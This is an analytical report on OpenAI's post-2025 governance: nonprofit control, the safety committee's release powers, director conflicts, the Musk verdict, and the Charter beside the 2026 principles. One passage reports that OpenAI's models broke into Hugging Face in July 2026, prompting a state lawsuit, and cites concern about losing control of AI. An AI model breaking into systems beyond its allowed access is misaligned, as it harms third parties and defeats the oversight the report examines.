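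The third important condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the nonprofit's directors. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security decisions. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but it is less clear whether it could stop OpenAI from training a model or using one internally. Those activities may pose the greatest danger.

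| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The Charter and the mission | A balance between shareholders and a public purpose | The mission on safety and security, and a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | Only its votes as a shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Attorneys general's power | Through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit and the 2025 conditions |
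| The Charter | In the company's agreements | Not mentioned | The PBC must publish it |

California can take disputes over its agreement with the nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no penalty for breaking it, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Because the PBC is not a party, California would probably have to act through the nonprofit's control of the business. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

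### Where the conditions are weak

The PBC's certificate of incorporation includes the mission and the safety rule but, according to Not For Private Gain, not the Charter. Directors would therefore violate the certificate if they put profit before the mission on a safety question, but ignoring a specific promise in the Charter would at most break the agreements with the two states. Before 2025, the company's agreements put the Charter itself before profit.

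OpenAI may also be free to edit the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a loss of the nonprofit's special rights or a move out of the state. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for a separate list of decisions. Neither list includes changes to the Charter. California's agreement refers to the Charter "as published" at an address on OpenAI's website, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. Both attorneys general would probably object if OpenAI removed a promise, but the California agreement does not clearly forbid it.

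#### The same people on both boards

The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, called Class N, and can dismiss them. In October 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have had to dismiss themselves to replace the whole board. These powers would give the nonprofit strong control if the two boards were separate.

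OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had doubted in 2014 that one AI project could overpower the world. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

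The directors who serve on both boards must act for the mission and the public when they sit on the nonprofit's board, but on the PBC's board they can also consider shareholders, except on safety. They attend yearly training on the difference. This can reduce confusion about which duty applies, but it does little to stop a director from knowingly putting the share price first.

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. The campaign site lists possible conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the chip company it had considered buying in 2017. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Altman also has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

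These holdings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in the Charter to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest". None of this proves that OpenAI got a bad deal, and it does need chips.

#### Shareholders' power to remove directors

Shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. *Not For Private Gain* warns that shareholders could use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously.

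A removal would be difficult for now, because it would need the support of two-thirds of the shares. If the nonprofit voted the 26% it received in October 2025 against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with about 27%, could then defeat the removal by siding with the nonprofit, because the remaining shareholders hold only about 47%.

Removing directors gets easier as OpenAI sells new shares. If the nonprofit's stake falls to 22%, the required share of the other votes drops to about 85%. Even then, shareholders could remove only three members of the nine-person board each year, and only the nonprofit could appoint their replacements. The threat of removal might make directors more cautious about upsetting investors, but removing them would be a slow way to take over the company.

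A stock market listing could affect the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. That control lasts only as long as the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control, which gives them enough time to go to court but no explicit veto. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contract would remain in force after a listing.

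#### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI argues that the restructuring made the nonprofit stronger. In its May 2025 letter, it told Bonta that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also gain the money and technology to spread the benefits of AI. The PBC must lend the nonprofit staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

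The attorneys general also defend the result. California's attorney general, Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI prioritizes safety and uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Jennings pointed to a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

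They are right if the outcome is compared with the plan of December 2024, and even Not For Private Gain calls it a substantial improvement. But the nonprofit lost the control it had over most business decisions under the 2019 structure. State oversight could still be more active than before. Until 2025 the attorneys general could question OpenAI about its mission but had no regular occasion to do so. Now its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. How effective this oversight is will depend largely on whether those officials have enough time and expertise to ask the right questions.

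### How the safety committee has used its powers

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who does not sit on the PBC's board, chairs the committee. Testifying at the Musk trial in May 2026, he said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

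Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control of safety has had some effect, because delaying a model costs money and OpenAI accepted the delays. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The formal requests may date from before October 2025, since the committee already existed. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly.

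The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been thinking about oversight. Still, the attorneys general had left safety decisions with the nonprofit because they did not want the PBC to have the final say.

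After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. Christiano joined the committee two months later. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI companies by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He also attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). His appointment gives the committee another expert, but part-time directors still do the work.

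In November 2026, without waiting for the committee, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the July incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. A company with no charter or charitable mission could face the same claims. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks a court order as well as fines, so a judge could tell OpenAI how to test its models.

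Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the state has not gotten what it needs from the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to in 2025. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

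Another California law, SB 53, can penalize an AI company that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI responded in May 2026 by publishing a new framework to comply with the law, separate from its older and stricter one. Not For Private Gain notes that only the older document includes a promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI still describes both as its policy, but it faces fines under SB 53 only for breaking the newer, weaker one.

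### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises as a donor. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity" and Microsoft of helping them. He asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

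On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoff dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so a claim with a three-year limit could not rest on harm he suffered before August 2021. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company two years before that cutoff.

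The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said that substantial evidence supported it. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had promised Musk to remain a nonprofit, or whether his donations came without conditions, as OpenAI's lawyers argued.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, International Business Times Australia reported that his company xAI had appealed to that court in a separate trade secrets case, but it described his appeal against the OpenAI verdict only as promised.

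Even a win for Musk would have established little about the Charter, since he sued over what the founders had told him as a donor, mostly before the Charter existed. The verdict does show how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's promises, because the deadline to sue may pass before a change looks serious enough to justify a lawsuit. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not settle what they could do.

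### The Charter beside the 2026 principles

Altman published *Our principles*, a new set of promises, on April 26, 2026, at about the time the trial over OpenAI's earlier promises began. *Our principles* does not mention the Charter, and the two documents cover somewhat different topics.

| Subject | The Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Use any influence over AGI for "the benefit of all" | Put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" |
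| Concentrated power | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist the consolidation of power, and let democratic processes settle key decisions |
| Duty and conflicts | Put humanity first and minimize conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to use it | Build safe systems and help society defend itself against new dangers |
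| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it, if it is value-aligned and safety-conscious | No equivalent, but OpenAI expects to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious problems |
| Technical leadership | Be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" | No equivalent, but OpenAI plans huge amounts of infrastructure |
| Openness | Provide public goods, including safety and policy research | Explain any changes to its principles |

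The new text is broader than the Charter on concentrated power. OpenAI promised in the Charter only to avoid enabling harmful uses of AI, while Altman also says that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. The new text is less complete on OpenAI's own conduct. It omits the duty to humanity and the promise about conflicts of interest, which are the two commitments that an investor or a director with outside holdings would find most inconvenient.

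The new text is also easier to change. Altman writes that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, and gives the example of trading some of its users' freedom for more protection against AI's dangers. A company in a fast-moving field needs some flexibility, but a commitment is most useful when the company no longer wants to keep it, which is also when the company is most likely to find reasons to change it.

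#### Whether OpenAI dropped the promise to stop competing

The day after the new principles were published, Euronews (2026) correctly reported that they did not mention stepping aside for another project. In the closest passage, Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems of alignment, safety or society before OpenAI goes any further with its own work.

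This passage covers some cases that the Charter's promise does not. It can apply when no rival is ahead, and it doesn't require OpenAI to judge whether a rival has good values. It also implies that OpenAI itself might have to wait. However, Altman says only that he expects such periods, whereas OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the Charter. He doesn't say when one would begin. OpenAI could also collaborate with every other laboratory and still try to finish first.

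The omission alone does not cancel the older promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, introduced as a description of "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and it was still there in September with the promise intact. OpenAI could not simply take it down, because the PBC agreed to publish it. Altman had also just promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and OpenAI would have broken that new promise the same day if it had given up one of its best-known commitments without saying so.

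OpenAI's behavior nevertheless suggests that the newer document matters more to it. In its public policy agenda of June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work, and it linked to Altman's text. OpenAI now has two sets of principles and has not said which one prevails if they conflict. The new principles omit the promise to stop competing, but OpenAI has not withdrawn it. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to invoke the promise could still cite the Charter and the 2025 conditions, but not the new principles.

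OpenAI could clear this up in its report on progress toward the mission. The 2025 conditions require the PBC to publish one at least once a year, which Delaware law does not normally require of a PBC. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to include a statement on the promise, disclose the committee's contract and explain how directors handle their two sets of duties. No report had appeared by September 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December, more than a year after the restructuring on October 28, 2025.
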